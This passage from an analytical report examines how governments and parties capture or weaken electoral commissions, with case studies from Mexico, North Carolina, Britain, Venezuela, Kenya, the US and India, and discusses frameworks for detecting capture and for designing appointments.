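A reform in 2014 turned the IFE into the National Electoral Institute (INE) and gave it more power over state elections. During these years the presidency passed from the PRI to the PAN, back to the PRI, and in 2018 to López Obrador, by then the leader of a new party, Morena. Every large party had recently been in opposition or could expect to be there soon, which is when an independent commission is most attractive as insurance against losing power.

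### The 2023 "Plan B"

López Obrador had won under the INE's supervision with 53% of the vote, but he never forgave the institution for his 2006 defeat. In 2022 he proposed replacing it with a body whose members the public would elect. The change required a constitutional amendment, and Morena and its allies lacked the two-thirds majority to pass it.

He then turned to ordinary laws, which need only a simple majority. The package, known as Plan B, would have cut most of the INE's permanent career staff, many of whom organise elections in local districts. The INE's president, Lorenzo Córdova, warned that it would "blow up the elections", according to Mexico News Daily's *Senate approves 'Plan B' electoral reform weakening the INE*. He argued that the 2024 election should be held under the rules that had given Mexico political stability. Large crowds marched in defence of the institute.

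Congress passed Plan B, but the Supreme Court struck down most of it in two rulings in May and June 2023. Most of the justices found that legislators had rushed the laws through without enough time to read or debate them. The court therefore did not have to decide how far Congress may shrink a commission, and legislators could have passed similar cuts by following proper procedure.

### The case for a cheaper commission

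The government's main argument is cost. President Claudia Sheinbaum's proposal, officially summarized in Gobierno de México's *Iniciativa de Reforma Electoral* (2026), aimed to make elections 25% cheaper, counting spending on parties, state electoral bodies and tribunals as well as the INE. It also proposed removing duplicated functions and paying no electoral official more than the president. In a February 2026 poll cited in Harrison's *After Sheinbaum's Electoral Reform Stalls, What Comes Next?*, over 80% of people supported cutting party funds and electing more legislators directly.

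The INE costs more than similar bodies elsewhere, but the legislative expert Georgina de la Fuente told Harrison that this is because it has more duties, such as auditing party spending and issuing the voter card that most Mexicans use as identification. High salaries are easier to criticize, but cutting them would save little. If all 11 members of its council earned 100,000 pesos a month more than the president (a hypothetical figure), reducing their pay to the president's level would save 13.2 million pesos a year, or about 0.04% of the INE's 2027 budget. Large savings would have to come from cutting staff, equipment or duties.

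Morena also accuses the INE of bias. For years the older parties divided its council seats among themselves, and researchers have found that commissioners often voted with the party that had sponsored them. In 2021, the INE cancelled the candidacies of two Morena politicians running for governor because they had not reported campaign spending. The tribunal agreed with the INE, but the penalty was severe for the offence. But Morena has won two presidential elections and most governorships under the INE, so any bias did not stop it. Critics also fear that Morena's remedy would make the commission depend on Morena.

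### The reform of 2025 and 2026

Sheinbaum, who succeeded López Obrador in 2024, appointed a commission in August 2025 to draft a new reform. She was in a stronger position than he had been, because Morena and its allies had won more than two thirds of the lower house and a 2024 reform had led to an elected Supreme Court that Harrison describes as more closely allied to the government.

The lower house nevertheless rejected the proposal on 11 March 2026, with 259 votes in favour and 234 against, well short of the two thirds it needed. Reuters' *Mexico's lower house rejects Sheinbaum's electoral reform, 'Plan B' looms* (2026) reports that Morena's usual allies, the Green Party and the Labor Party, withheld their support. The bill would have cut their public funding and changed how legislators are elected, which might have reduced their number of seats. Courts and protesters played little part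 in the defeat.

Sheinbaum's own Plan B was much milder, and only part of it passed. The *Decreto por el que se reforman los artículos 115* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2026), published on 23 April, put the cap on electoral officials' pay into the constitution and banned publicly funded extras such as private health insurance. It did not change the rules for appointing the INE's council. In November, *Sheinbaum Says She Will Present Her Electoral Reform Proposal Again* (Olivares Alonso and Hernández, 2026) reported that she would try again after the June 2027 elections.

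By then the INE's president, Guadalupe Taddei, had resigned in October over alleged irregularities in contracts (Ledesma, 2026, *Guadalupe Taddei, ascenso y caída*). Her term was due to run until 2032. A 2024 law had let the president appoint senior managers without the council's approval. When the council swore in an interim president, it asked Congress to restore collective decision-making (Ponce, Zepeda and Dávila, 2026, *INE sesiona para formalizar a presidenta interina*).

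The lower house then cut about 6 billion pesos from the INE's 2027 budget, La Verdad's *Consuman diputados recorte al INE* (2026) reports. That left 36.774 billion pesos, about 14% less than without the cut. Zócalo's *Avalan quitarle a INE 5 mmdp en PEF 2027 tras escándalo* (2026) describes an earlier committee vote on the cut as punishment for the contracts scandal. But the money also pays for the 2027 elections, and cutting it does not punish the officials who signed the contracts. Some Morena legislators wanted further cuts, but Méndez and Camacho (2026) report in *Diputados descartan nuevos recortes al INE* that the house dropped their proposal.

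The choice of Taddei's successor has been delayed until January 2027, and Morena blames a lawsuit by the PAN. The rules still require two thirds of the lower house, or 334 deputies if all 500 vote. Morena and its allies have 365, according to Arellano's *Atorón para relevo en el INE empuja una definición por mayoría* (2026). The PRI once had to bargain with its opponents to reach two thirds, but Morena now has to bargain only with its allies. *La Suprema Corte deberá elegir a la nueva presidenta del INE* (El Imparcial, 2026) reports that if the deputies miss their deadline, the Supreme Court must draw lots among the five best-rated candidates.

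### A dominant party that no longer expects to lose

Under the insurance theory, if Morena's leaders put their chance of governing next term at 80%, they would benefit from a neutral commission only if bias would hurt them more than four times as much in opposition as it would help them in office. The theory therefore predicts that a party this secure will try to take control back, and that any resistance will come from parties that expect to be weak. The March vote partly fits this prediction. The Greens and Labor are in the governing coalition, but they voted like small parties that might one day need protection from it.

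Even a party that is certain to win can benefit from a friendly electoral commission. Magaloni notes that dominant parties want very large majorities, both to discourage challengers and to control constitutional change. In Mexico's 2024 election, Morena's coalition won about 54% of the vote for the lower house and 73% of the seats. The constitution limits how far a party's share of seats may exceed its share of votes, and the council of the electoral commission (INE) applied that limit to each party separately instead of to the coalition. The government could defend this decision by citing the constitution's wording and earlier practice, but the decision helped produce the two-thirds majority that passed the judicial reform.

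In Magaloni's theory, rulers delegate to an independent commission when they expect to win, so confidence alone does not lead a party to take over the commission. The party's choice depends on whether the opposition can still make a disputed victory damaging to the party. Morena would therefore gain little by keeping a commission that the PAN and PRI accept unless those parties could organize mass protests or frighten investors after the 2027 elections.

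If a country has a commission mainly because of foreign pressure or imitation, a dominant party can be expected to keep the commission and its legal independence but cut its budget or appoint friendlier members. Mexico's pay cap and budget cut fit that pattern, but they also fit sincere austerity combined with anger over a scandal.

The choice of the INE's next president should be more revealing. If Morena's coalition imposes a loyalist over the opposition's objections, the choice would fit both the insurance argument and Magaloni's account of a weak opposition. If the coalition agrees on someone the PAN can accept, despite having the votes to refuse, fear of a disputed election would be the more natural explanation. A lottery would be harder to interpret, since much would depend on who picked the five finalists.

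## How do ruling parties capture a commission?

A commission is captured when it serves one party or the incumbent government although it should be neutral. Mexico's governing party tried to remake the country's commission by amending the constitution, but fell short of the two-thirds vote it needed. Other methods need only an ordinary law, and some need no law at all. A ruling party can move the power of appointment to an office it holds, issue instructions to the commission, choose who fills its opponents' seats, or leave seats empty. A chair can also exclude the other members from decisions.

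Most of these steps have legitimate uses, and the people accused of misusing them usually offer a justification. The cases here became known because somebody objected, so they don't show how common capture is.

### Moving the power to appoint: North Carolina

For more than a century, North Carolina's governor appointed the five members of the state elections board. No more than three could belong to one party, so the governor's party normally had a 3–2 majority. After a Democrat, Roy Cooper, won the governorship in 2016, the Republican legislature repeatedly passed laws to take the appointments away from him. Courts blocked them, and in 2018 about 62% of voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have given legislative leaders the main say over appointments.

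In November 2024, voters elected another Democrat, Josh Stein, as governor and a Republican, Dave Boliek, as state auditor, an official who mainly checks how state agencies spend money. The following month, the legislature overrode Cooper's veto of a bill that was presented as hurricane relief but also gave the auditor the power to appoint the elections board. Cooper and Stein sued, and a panel of trial judges ruled two to one in April 2025 that the transfer was unconstitutional. A week later, the state's Court of Appeals let the transfer take effect without explaining why.

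Boliek appointed three Republicans and two Democrats. He also gained the right to name the chairs of the 100 county boards. The other four members of each board are split evenly between the parties, so Republicans soon had a majority in every county.

Within a week, the new state board voted three to two to replace the executive director with a lawyer who had worked for the Republican speaker of the state house. The previous board had corrected the voter registration form but declined to contact people already registered whose records lacked a driving licence or social security number. After the federal Justice Department sued in May 2025, the new board agreed to ask roughly 100,000 voters for the missing details. Anyone who did not reply could vote only with a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have checked the voter's identity.

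Republican legislators replied that the old board was partisan too, that voters statewide elect the auditor, and that the constitution lets the legislature divide duties among executive officers. The board said federal law required the missing numbers. These are reasonable points. Republicans now have the same majority that Democrats had under Cooper, and asking for a missing number is much milder than cancelling a registration.

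The timing is harder to defend, because the legislature moved the power only after it knew which party had won each office. It is hard to believe it would have done so if voters had elected a Democratic auditor and a Republican governor. A party that can reassign appointments after every election can keep them even when it loses the office that makes them.

No one knows whether the change has affected any election result. The lack of measurable bias among American clerks is little reassurance, because North Carolina's state board makes many of the rules every county must follow.

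### Issuing instructions: the United Kingdom

The Elections Act 2022 allowed a minister to give Britain's Electoral Commission a "strategy and policy statement" setting out the government's priorities for elections and the commission's part in meeting them. The commission must "have regard" to the statement, which in English law generally means it must consider the guidance but may depart from it for good reason. It must also report every year on what it has done in response.

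Ministers said the statement would make the commission more accountable to Parliament, because some MPs had lost confidence in it. *Democracy in danger* (Hawley and Parrett-Jung, 2025), a report for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, describes how the commission had investigated the Conservatives' spending in the 2015 election and how, in 2020, the party's co-chair joined calls to reform or abolish it. The House of Lords then won some limits. A statement cannot refer to investigations of a particular person, and Parliament has to approve it, which a government with a majority can usually count on.

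In 2024 the think tank Policy Exchange offered a more general defence, arguing that only ministers who answer to voters should set the broad direction of a public body. That argument makes sense for a body that carries out government policy but is much weaker for one that enforces spending limits against the ministers' own party. The chair of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister, told Parliament that comparing the commission with ordinary regulators was a false analogy.

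Labour opposed the power and voted against the Conservatives' statement in early 2024. In July 2025, a year after winning office, it announced that it would keep the power and write its own statement. The power was still in force when Hawley and Parrett-Jung published their report that September.

They blame it for Britain's fall in V-Dem's ranking of commission autonomy, from 15th in 2020 to 30th in 2021, 52nd in 2023 and 49th in 2024. The dates only partly support this. Britain lost 15 places in 2021, when ministers had only announced the plan, and rose three places in 2024, the year the first statement came into effect. Experts may have lowered Britain's score in anticipation, or they may have disliked other changes in the same Act, such as the requirement to show photo identification.

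The ranking also exaggerates the change, because many countries have similar scores near the top. Britain's score fell from 3.74 to 3.12 on a scale from 0 to 4, where a 3 is still the second-best answer. The public seems to have been less worried than the experts. The share of people who trusted the commission to act as an independent regulator rose from 43% in 2023 to 59% in 2025, while the power remained in law.

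The main danger is therefore what a later government might do. It could issue a statement declaring free speech its priority and use it to discourage the commission from policing campaign money. The commission would be free to disagree, but its budget goes through a parliamentary committee. The party in government held a majority of that committee's seats between 2019 and 2021, and half of them in 2025. If the commission ignored the statement, it might have to explain itself to the same people who decide how much money it needs.

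### Choosing the opposition's members: Venezuela

Venezuela's constitution calls for a five-member electoral council without party ties, chosen by two thirds of the National Assembly. In practice, the parties have treated some seats as belonging to the government and others to the opposition. The council chosen in 2021 included two respected opposition figures. It ended early, in June 2023, when its pro-government members resigned and the assembly decided to appoint a new council.

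Most opposition parties had boycotted the previous legislative election, and President Nicolás Maduro's allies held more than 90% of the assembly. They could therefore choose all five members of the electoral commission, including the two with links to the opposition. They picked Elvis Amoroso as chair. As comptroller general, he had barred the leading opposition politician, María Corina Machado, from public office.

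The assembly's control over the opposition seats was useful to the ruling party but incomplete. A month after the presidential election of 28 July 2024, one of the two opposition members, Juan Carlos Delpino, said publicly that he had seen no evidence for the official result. The other did not join him, and neither could have stopped the three pro-government members from announcing the result.

Amoroso had declared Maduro the winner shortly after midnight on election night, with 80% of the votes counted. The council gave these figures:

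| Candidate | Votes announced | Percentage announced |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolás Maduro | 5,150,092 | 51.2% |
| Edmundo González | 4,445,978 | 44.2% |
| All others | 462,704 | 4.6% |

The vote total is 10,058,774. Exactly 51.2% of that is 5,150,092.3 and exactly 44.2% is 4,445,978.1, so both candidates' counts match a one-decimal percentage of the total, rounded to the nearest whole vote. With about 10 million votes, neighbouring one-decimal percentages are some 10,000 votes apart, so a real count has about a one in 10,000 chance of matching one this closely. The chance that two candidates' counts both do is about one in 100 million.

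The council read out the vote totals as a count, but someone had evidently calculated them from rounded percentages. This does not prove that the percentages were invented, because an official who had only the percentages might have done the same.

The council never published the results from each polling station, which would have settled the matter. The government said a cyberattack had disrupted the transmission of results. The Supreme Court, whose judges were loyal to Maduro, examined the council's material in private and upheld his victory on 22 August.

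Each voting machine printed a paper tally before sending its results, and the parties' witnesses were entitled to copies, so a cyberattack could explain only a delay in publishing the results. The opposition collected and published tallies from more than 80% of the machines, which gave González about 67% of the vote and Maduro about 30%. A United Nations panel examined a sample of these tallies and found that they had the security features of the originals. The panel also knew of no precedent in modern democratic elections for announcing a winner without publishing detailed results. The Carter Center, which had observers in the country, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic.

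Capturing the electoral council let Venezuela's government decide what result was announced on election night and who took office. But the government could not control the evidence, because thousands of party witnesses had already taken home copies of the tally sheets.

### Leaving seats empty: Kenya and the United States

A government can also weaken a commission by leaving vacancies unfilled. Kenya had no electoral commissioners for more than two years. Four of the seven had rejected the result of the 2022 presidential election. Three of them resigned, and President William Ruto removed the fourth on the advice of a tribunal. The terms of the chair and the other two commissioners ended in January 2023, and a new commission did not take office until July 2025.

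The commission's staff stayed at work, but without commissioners they could not hold by-elections. The constituency of Banissa, whose MP died in March 2023, had no representative until a by-election in November 2025. The commission also missed a constitutional deadline of March 2024 for reviewing constituency boundaries.

Ruto's government blamed the opposition and the courts for the delay, with some justification. It had begun recruiting commissioners in early 2023 but stopped because opposition leaders demanded a say. The two sides negotiated for months before Parliament passed a new selection law in July 2024. Opposition parties then quarrelled over who would represent them on the selection panel, and lawsuits caused further delay. The delay seems to have been more the result of a stalemate than of a plan, though a president who had just won an election had less reason to hurry than his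 opponents did. It left the new commissioners only two years to prepare for the election due in August 2027.

A few departures can stop a commission from working, as happened at the US Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign finance. It has six seats, with no more than three for either party, and needs four members for most decisions. One Republican resigned in January 2025, President Donald Trump removed a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub, in February, and another Republican left at the end of April. Hawley and Parrett-Jung explain that with three members, the commission could not open investigations, issue advisory opinions or fully enforce the law. A third Republican left in October, leaving two members.

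The White House maintains that the president controls the whole executive branch, including agencies that Congress meant to be independent. Defenders of Weintraub's removal could add that her term had expired in 2007 and that she had stayed on only because nobody replaced her. The commission had also lacked a quorum before, for months in 2008 and for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020.

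When a commission cannot act, rule-breakers in both parties escape, so the inaction does not obviously favour either one. The delay has lasting consequences because the government generally has only five years to seek penalties for a violation. The president has the most influence over when the commission can act again, since nobody can fill a seat until he nominates someone. A president who expects complaints against his own campaign may prefer to delay nominations.

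### Keeping the other members in the dark: India

India's Election Commission has three members with equal votes. Under a 2023 law, they decide unanimously if they can and by majority if they cannot. On paper, the chief commissioner should therefore be unable to control the commission. Former chief commissioner O. P. Rawat told Singh and Savyasachi (2026) in *IE investigation* that the other two members can overrule the chief if they disagree with him.

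On 23 September 2026, the *Indian Express* reported that two of the three members of India's election commission, Sukhbir Singh Sandhu and Vivek Joshi, had recorded at least 14 objections in ten months to decisions issued in the commission's name. They said some of the decisions had been made without their knowledge. The third member is the chief commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar.

Most of the objections concerned the Special Intensive Revision, a campaign to check and rebuild the electoral rolls that began in the state of Bihar in June 2025. Officials had struck about 130 million names from the draft rolls. Many of those people will have died, moved away or registered twice, and the others can apply to return, so the figure does not reveal how many eligible voters lost their vote. The main complaints were these:

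- The online version of Form 6, which new voters use to register, asked whether the applicant's parents or grandparents had been on an earlier roll, and applicants could not continue without answering. The two commissioners warned that only the government could change the form.
- Local registration officers have the legal authority to decide who is on the roll, but the commission's central software sometimes overrode them, and the head of its IT division could restrict their access.
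- In West Bengal, someone had filed appeals against voters whom the courts had restored to the roll, without the commission's authority.
- A software fault left 97 eligible people off the final rolls in Goa.

Business Standard's *A question of independence* (2026) reports that West Bengal's electoral roll shrank by about 12% and that special tribunals faced 3.8 million appeals. The tribunals decided 126,194 of them in five months. At that pace, the rest would take another 12 years. An unauthorised appeal against an eligible voter could therefore leave that person's eligibility in doubt through at least two national elections, even if the appeal had no merit.

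The commission responded the same day, saying that all its decisions had been unanimous. The New Indian Express' *EC says reported internal objections were routine, rejects questions over its functioning* (2026) quotes it as calling the members' queries "standard administrative practice" at the drafting stage.

The commission gave the Supreme Court a fuller answer on 26 October, in an affidavit that all three commissioners approved. It explained there that a file goes to one commissioner, then the other, then the chief, and that a query noted along the way is not a decision. In urgent cases, members approve electronically and the approval is recorded in the file later. The commission denied having amended Form 6, saying that the question about relatives belonged to a separate declaration. However, it conceded that people could mistake the online display for an amendment, according to Roy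 (2026) in *No change to Form 6; members' approval obtained electronically in urgent matters*.

Both accounts could be largely true, because commissioners can agree on a policy and still learn too late how officials are carrying it out. The affidavit states that the three orders launching each stage of the revision were unanimous, and The Indian Awaaz's *ECI rejects Allegations that CEC Gyanesh Kumar acted unilaterally* (2026) dates them to June 2025, October 2025 and May 2026. The reported objections were mostly about what happened afterwards, such as how a form appeared on a screen, who could open a database and who filed an appeal.

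In one example from the affidavit, an office order of 28 July 2026 would have changed the position of a senior official on loan to the commission. Sandhu and Joshi wrote to the Cabinet Secretary, India's top civil servant, the next day. On 30 July they issued a joint direction, and the order never took effect. The commission cited this as proof that the dispute was about staffing, not the voter rolls. The episode also shows that the majority rule works when the majority learns of an order in time.

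The commission also told the court that it would act against officials who issue orders without proper approval. It has set up a committee to check whether its software complies with the law, and it removed the extra declaration from the online form in states where the revision had finished. Lavasa (2026), a former commissioner who recorded his own dissents in 2019, welcomes these steps in *Who controls your right to vote?* but wants the commission to explain what went wrong. He points out that unanimity would not have helped with Form 6, because the three commissioners have no power to amend it even when they agree.

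Supporters of the commission say that disagreement is normal. IANS's *SIR and the dissent debate* (2026) cites a case from 2009, when one chief commissioner recommended removing a colleague for alleged partisanship. In the 1990s, another went to court to challenge the creation of a three-member commission. Given these cases, Rawat goes too far in calling the latest dispute unprecedented. But the earlier disputes were about who should sit on the commission, while this one is about whether its members knew what it was doing.

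The evidence published so far points to control by the chair and his officials. It does not show that the government gave them orders or that the deletions helped the ruling party. The government's majority on the panel that selects commissioners makes such suspicions natural, but the same panel also chose Sandhu and Joshi. Mohanty (2026) reports in *SC refuses to suspend CEC Gyanesh Kumar* that the Supreme Court declined in October to suspend Kumar while it considered the matter. Opposition politicians have since asked the court to make the commission answer 48 written questions. The next hearing is on 9 December (Roy, *Rahul Gandhi's plea to serve 48 interrogatories on ECI*).

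### When the opposition does the damage

Attahiru Jega, who once chaired Nigeria's commission, and a co-author reasoned that if elected governments across Africa were weakening their commissions, the commissions' ratings should be falling. They examined PEI ratings of how commissions performed in 48 African countries between 2012 and 2022, and V-Dem's autonomy ratings for 51 countries from 2006. The co-author's summary in The Conversation reports no general decline. Autonomy fell in about as many countries as it rose, and in many it went up and down.

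They then studied Ghana and Zambia, where electoral commissions had lost autonomy despite peaceful changes of government. They attribute most of the decline in Ghana to growing hostility between the two main parties. During the 1990s and 2000s, the commission settled disagreements in a committee where all the parties met. As the committee lost influence, parties took their complaints to the courts and the media. Appointments became a partisan issue, and whichever party was in opposition routinely attacked the commission's credibility. The lawsuits damaged its reputation for competence, and over time its independence suffered too.

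Zambia looks more like a typical case of capture. Observers found that the commission enforced the rules unevenly before the 2016 and 2021 elections, when the Patriotic Front was in power. Even there, the study attributes much of the problem to older weaknesses. The law had long given presidents considerable power over the commission's leadership and money, and the commission had lacked administrative capacity since its creation in 1996. The commission still ran an election in 2021 that the Patriotic Front lost, and power changed hands peacefully.

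The continental figures are weaker evidence than they seem. One would expect an even split between rises and falls if some governments attacked their commissions while others left theirs alone. A sharper test would be whether autonomy fell mainly in the countries where democracy as a whole was declining.

In Ghana, President Nana Akufo-Addo dismissed the commission's chair in 2018 after a judicial inquiry found misconduct. The opposition regarded her successor as partisan, so its attacks may have been partly sincere. But the same successor announced the opposition's victory in 2024, which a captured commission would have had strong reason to avoid.

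The measure is also hard to interpret. V-Dem asks experts about a commission's autonomy from the government, and a lawsuit by the opposition does not put the commission under the government's control. The lawsuit may push commissioners towards the government if only the government still defends them, and it may also just lower the experts' opinion of the commission. Ghana scored 3.15 in 2024, slightly above Britain.

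An opposition party that suspects capture faces a dilemma. Accusing a captured commission is often the only way to bring in courts and observers, but a false accusation against a neutral one leads voters to disbelieve the next result, even if the accuser wins.

### How to detect capture

Outsiders need a way to tell a captured commission from one that is merely unpopular. *Understanding and Assessing Electoral Commission Independence* (Cheeseman and Elklit, 2020) provides a checklist for observers, journalists and civic groups. It has 11 indicators in three categories: the commission's legal standing and leadership, its freedom to make decisions, and its control over money.

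The questions cover both law and practice. On tenure, for example, an assessor asks how long commissioners serve and who may remove them, then whether anyone has lost the job for a reason other than misconduct or incapacity. The assessor also asks whether the commission changed after a new government took office or after a disputed election, whether anyone has threatened its members, and whether it chooses its own staff.

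The assessor gives each category 0, 1 or 2 points. Within a category, tenure and other crucial matters should count for more than minor ones. A total of 5 or 6 means "highly independent", 3 or 4 means "moderately independent", and anything lower means "not independent".

Adding the points can hide a serious lack of independence. A commission with excellent laws and full control of its decisions but no control over its money would score 2, 2 and 0. Its total of 4 would rate it as moderately independent, even though a government could stop its work by withholding funds. Cheeseman and Elklit recognise this problem and suggest that assessors consider treating a zero in any category as a fail. Under that rule, nine of the 13 combinations of marks that add up to 3 or 4 would fail.

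They tried the framework on Kenya in 2017, Albania and Nepal. The main concern in Albania was partisanship, and in Nepal it was the commission's limited authority. None of the three counted as highly independent, and in some cases it was hard to choose between the two lower grades because the important evidence is often secret or disputed. Relations between a ruling party and a commission can change quickly, so they recommend a new assessment at every election.

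Some methods of capture are easier for outsiders to see than others. Anyone can read the laws that moved the power of appointment in North Carolina or allowed British ministers to issue a statement, and count the empty seats on Kenya's commission. The Indian dispute became public only because someone gave internal notes to a newspaper, and the Venezuelan case rested on tally sheets that party witnesses had kept. An assessor who relied on statutes and official statements would have missed most of what happened in India and Venezuela.

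Venezuela would even have earned some credit under the framework, because the right to announce a result without another body's approval is one of its marks of independence, and Amoroso used that right. In India, the relevant warning sign is staff taking over decisions that belong to the commissioners, which Cheeseman and Elklit mention in passing.

The framework also gives credit to a commission that sometimes decides against the ruling party. This test is sensible where the ruling party is the main threat, but it can mislead where the main threat is someone else. Thailand's commission is formally very independent, but Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Understanding election commissions as interdependent institutions* argues that its founders designed it to protect an unelected conservative elite from elected politicians. More independence from politicians would not make such a commission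 fairer. Thailand's commission can disqualify candidates and request the dissolution of parties, and in 2024 the Constitutional Court granted its request to dissolve Move Forward, which had won the most seats in the 2023 election.

A more reliable check is to compare how a commission treats the same conduct by different parties. Suppose government candidates and opposition candidates filed ten late spending reports each, and the commission fined two of the government's candidates and eight of the opposition's. If it treated both sides alike, a gap at least that wide in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. For the comparison to be fair, the reports must be similarly late and serious. The commission must also publish its decisions.

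## Who should choose the commissioners?

A government that chooses the commissioners seldom has to give them orders, because it can pick people who already agree with it. Countries try to prevent this by giving the seats to rival parties, experts without party ties, or judges, or by dividing the appointments among several institutions.

Nobody has shown that one of these designs works best everywhere. In Latin America, Hartlyn and colleagues found acceptable elections most often under professional commissions, but the margins of error for professional and multi-party commissions overlapped. The labels can also be misleading, since the members of Mexico's best-known council of experts got their seats through bargaining between parties.

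### Parties, experts, judges and mixtures

When rival parties name the commissioners, each party has a nominee present while the commission hires staff, approves ballots and adds up results. This makes secret rigging difficult, and a party finds it harder to reject a result that its own nominee approved.

This depends on a real balance between the parties. Suppose each party in a five-party parliament gets one seat on the commission. If two small parties vote with the government, its side holds three of the five seats, even if the small parties have few voters. Joseph points out that such a rule can tempt politicians to create bogus parties.

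Party nominees also share some interests. They may all prefer rules that make it hard for a new party to register, and a party founded after the others have divided the commission's seats has no nominee to represent it. The cross-country evidence on party oversight is mildly unfavourable, but it comes from Nascimento's study, which has a mislabelled table.

Excluding the parties leaves room for people who know how to run an election. Nigeria's constitution bars party members from the commission, but the president appoints the commissioners with the Senate's approval, so a president with a friendly Senate can choose sympathisers who never joined a party. Joseph adds that people may suspect a commissioner of bias because of ethnic background, language or past activities. In a divided country, a party may feel safer with a commission that includes both its own nominee and an opponent's open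 supporter than with a stranger whom the government calls neutral.

Several Latin American countries appointed judges to their electoral commissions because their presidents had repeatedly interfered in elections. In Costa Rica and Guatemala, every commissioner is a serving judge. Judges usually have secure jobs and are used to giving reasons for their decisions, but they are only as independent as the courts they come from. All ten members of Egypt's commission are judges, and its elections are still of very poor quality. Appointing judges also gives a party that wants to control elections another reason to corrupt the courts.

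In South Korea, the president appoints three of the nine election commissioners, the National Assembly selects three, and the chief justice nominates three. The president's three appointees therefore need support from two other members to form a majority. If the governing party also secured two of the assembly's three seats, however, it would have five of the nine. The president also appoints the chief justice, with the assembly's consent, so a party that controlled both the presidency and the assembly for long enough could influence all nine seats.

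Dividing the seats does not protect a commission against force. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, months after his party lost an assembly election, and sent soldiers into the election commission's offices. He cited doubts about the security of its computer systems.

Other countries mix party nominees with outsiders. In Mozambique, the largest parties nominate ten of the 17 commissioners and the other seven represent civil society organisations. If the ruling party held five of the ten party seats, it would need the support of four of the seven outsiders for a majority, so it would matter a great deal which organisations named them.

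### How Mexico's experts voted

After the 1996 reform, all nine voting members of the council of Mexico's Federal Electoral Institute (IFE) were formally non-partisan, but the parties chose them through an informal bargain under a two-thirds rule. No party would name a majority of the council, and any party in the deal could veto another's candidate. Each party in the deal would propose members roughly in proportion to its seats, so every member had a known sponsor.

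Estévez, Magar and Rosas (2008), in *Partisanship in non-partisan electoral agencies and democratic compliance*, asked whether the sponsors mattered. They collected 1,699 council votes from October 1996 to July 2006. All the members agreed in 971 votes (57%). At least one member dissented or abstained in the other 728, but two or more members voted against the majority in fewer than 16% of all votes.

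Unanimous votes reveal nothing about how members differ, so the researchers used only the 728 contested ones. They estimated each member's "ideal point", a position on a single line, so that members who often vote together end up close to each other. In its usual form, the model is:

probability of voting yes = Φ(βx − α)

x is the member's position, and α and β describe the proposal. A higher α makes every member less likely to vote yes, while β determines which end of the line favours the proposal and how strongly. Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. For an invented proposal with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the chance of a yes vote would be 93% for a member at 1.95, 59% for a member at 0.73, and 1% for a member at −1.79.

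Estévez and colleagues estimated the members' positions and the proposals' features together, using only the votes. Their Bayesian method starts from a loose assumption about where members might stand, updates it with each vote, and produces a range of plausible positions. This helps when a council has only nine members. To fix the direction of the line, for each council they chose two votes with a clear political meaning. One was on whether to fine the National Action Party (PAN) because a clergyman had campaigned illegally for it. They treated abstentions as missing votes.

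These are the estimates for the first council, which sat from 1996 to 2000. PT is the Labor Party, a small party of the left:

| Member | Sponsor | Estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| Cárdenas | PRD | −1.79 |
| Cantú | PT | 0.42 |
| Zebadúa | PRD | 0.73 |
| Lujambio | PAN | 0.90 |
| Molinar | PAN | 1.09 |
| Merino | PRI | 1.95 |
| Woldenberg | PRI | 2.15 |
| Peschard | PRI | 2.28 |
| Barragán | PRD | 3.25 |

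The two PAN members are next to each other, as are the three PRI members. The obvious exception is Barragán, a nominee of the left who is at the opposite end from the left's other nominees.

Estévez and colleagues calculate that a random ordering would put three members from the left-wing parties first and the two PAN members next only about 0.3% of the time. That makes the result look more remarkable than it is, because any particular order is unlikely. It is fairer to calculate how often chance would put both PAN members side by side and all three PRI members side by side, anywhere on the line. With four members from the left, 30 of the 1,260 possible orders of the party labels meet this condition, or 2.4%. Chance is still a poor explanation, and their rank tests also found significant differences between the parties' nominees in all three periods they studied.

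By one count, 18 of the 20 people who served were in line with their sponsors. That count overstates how closely the PRD's nominees aligned with the party. Zebadúa's position is much closer to those of the PAN's two members than to that of Cárdenas, his fellow PRD nominee. In the first council, the PAN's two members voted the same way in 89% of contested votes and the PRI's three in 90%, but the PRD's three did so in only 8%, well below the 25% expected if each had voted by coin toss.

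The method shows that members with the same sponsor tended to vote alike, not that they took instructions. A party could get this result just by nominating people who already shared its views on electoral law, or by leading members to expect a job later. Molinar and Zebadúa both left the council in 2000 for government posts, Molinar under the PAN and Zebadúa with the PRD in the state of Chiapas. The voting data cannot separate selection from reward. Magar, Rosas and Estévez (2022) later allowed members' positions to change over time and described the evidence as generally, but not entirely, consistent with their account.

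### Why partisan members might still be fair

These commissioners oversaw the elections of 1997 and 2000, in which the PRI lost its majority and then the presidency. The losers accepted the results. Estévez and colleagues attribute this to party influence.

Supporters of letting parties choose commissioners argue that the parties' trust matters more than the public's, because a losing party decides whether to concede and its supporters tend to follow its lead. A party that has its own person on the council can expect its views to be heard, so it will accept an occasional ruling that hurts it. No party can use the council against the others, because none has a majority. In the first council, the winning side in contested votes averaged about seven of the nine members, more than any one party had sponsored. Parties could also appeal to the electoral tribunal, which gave members another reason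 to seek decisions everyone could accept.

Commissioners nominated by rival parties have good reason to punish each other's sponsors, so a council chosen this way need not be lenient toward the large parties. In 2003, Mexico's party-nominated electoral council fined the PRI a billion pesos over illegal campaign money linked to the state oil company.

When the council was chosen in late 2003, the PRD wanted its presidency, broke off negotiations at the last minute and ended up with no nominees. The PAN and the PRI sponsored four members each, and the Green Party sponsored one. The new members voted in party blocs less often than their predecessors had. The PRI's four agreed in 35% of contested votes and the PAN's four in 28%, though four people will usually agree less often than two or three. The PRD nevertheless called the council partisan and refused to accept defeat in 2006. If the theory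 is right, the PRD's lack of a nominee mattered more than anything the members did.

That reading is plausible, but it rests on a single case. The 2006 election was very close, and its loser might have disputed it under any council. The researchers also suggest that, in new democracies, commissions that accept party conflict do better than those that try to exclude it. They offer this as an idea for others to test, and a study of one country cannot settle it. Their evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that members with party sponsors can run clean elections, and that leaving out a major party is dangerous even if the people who take its seats behave well.

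### India's missing law

India's constitution lets the president appoint election commissioners, subject to any law that Parliament makes. The president acts on the government's advice. Parliament made no such law for more than 70 years, so the government of the day chose whom it liked.

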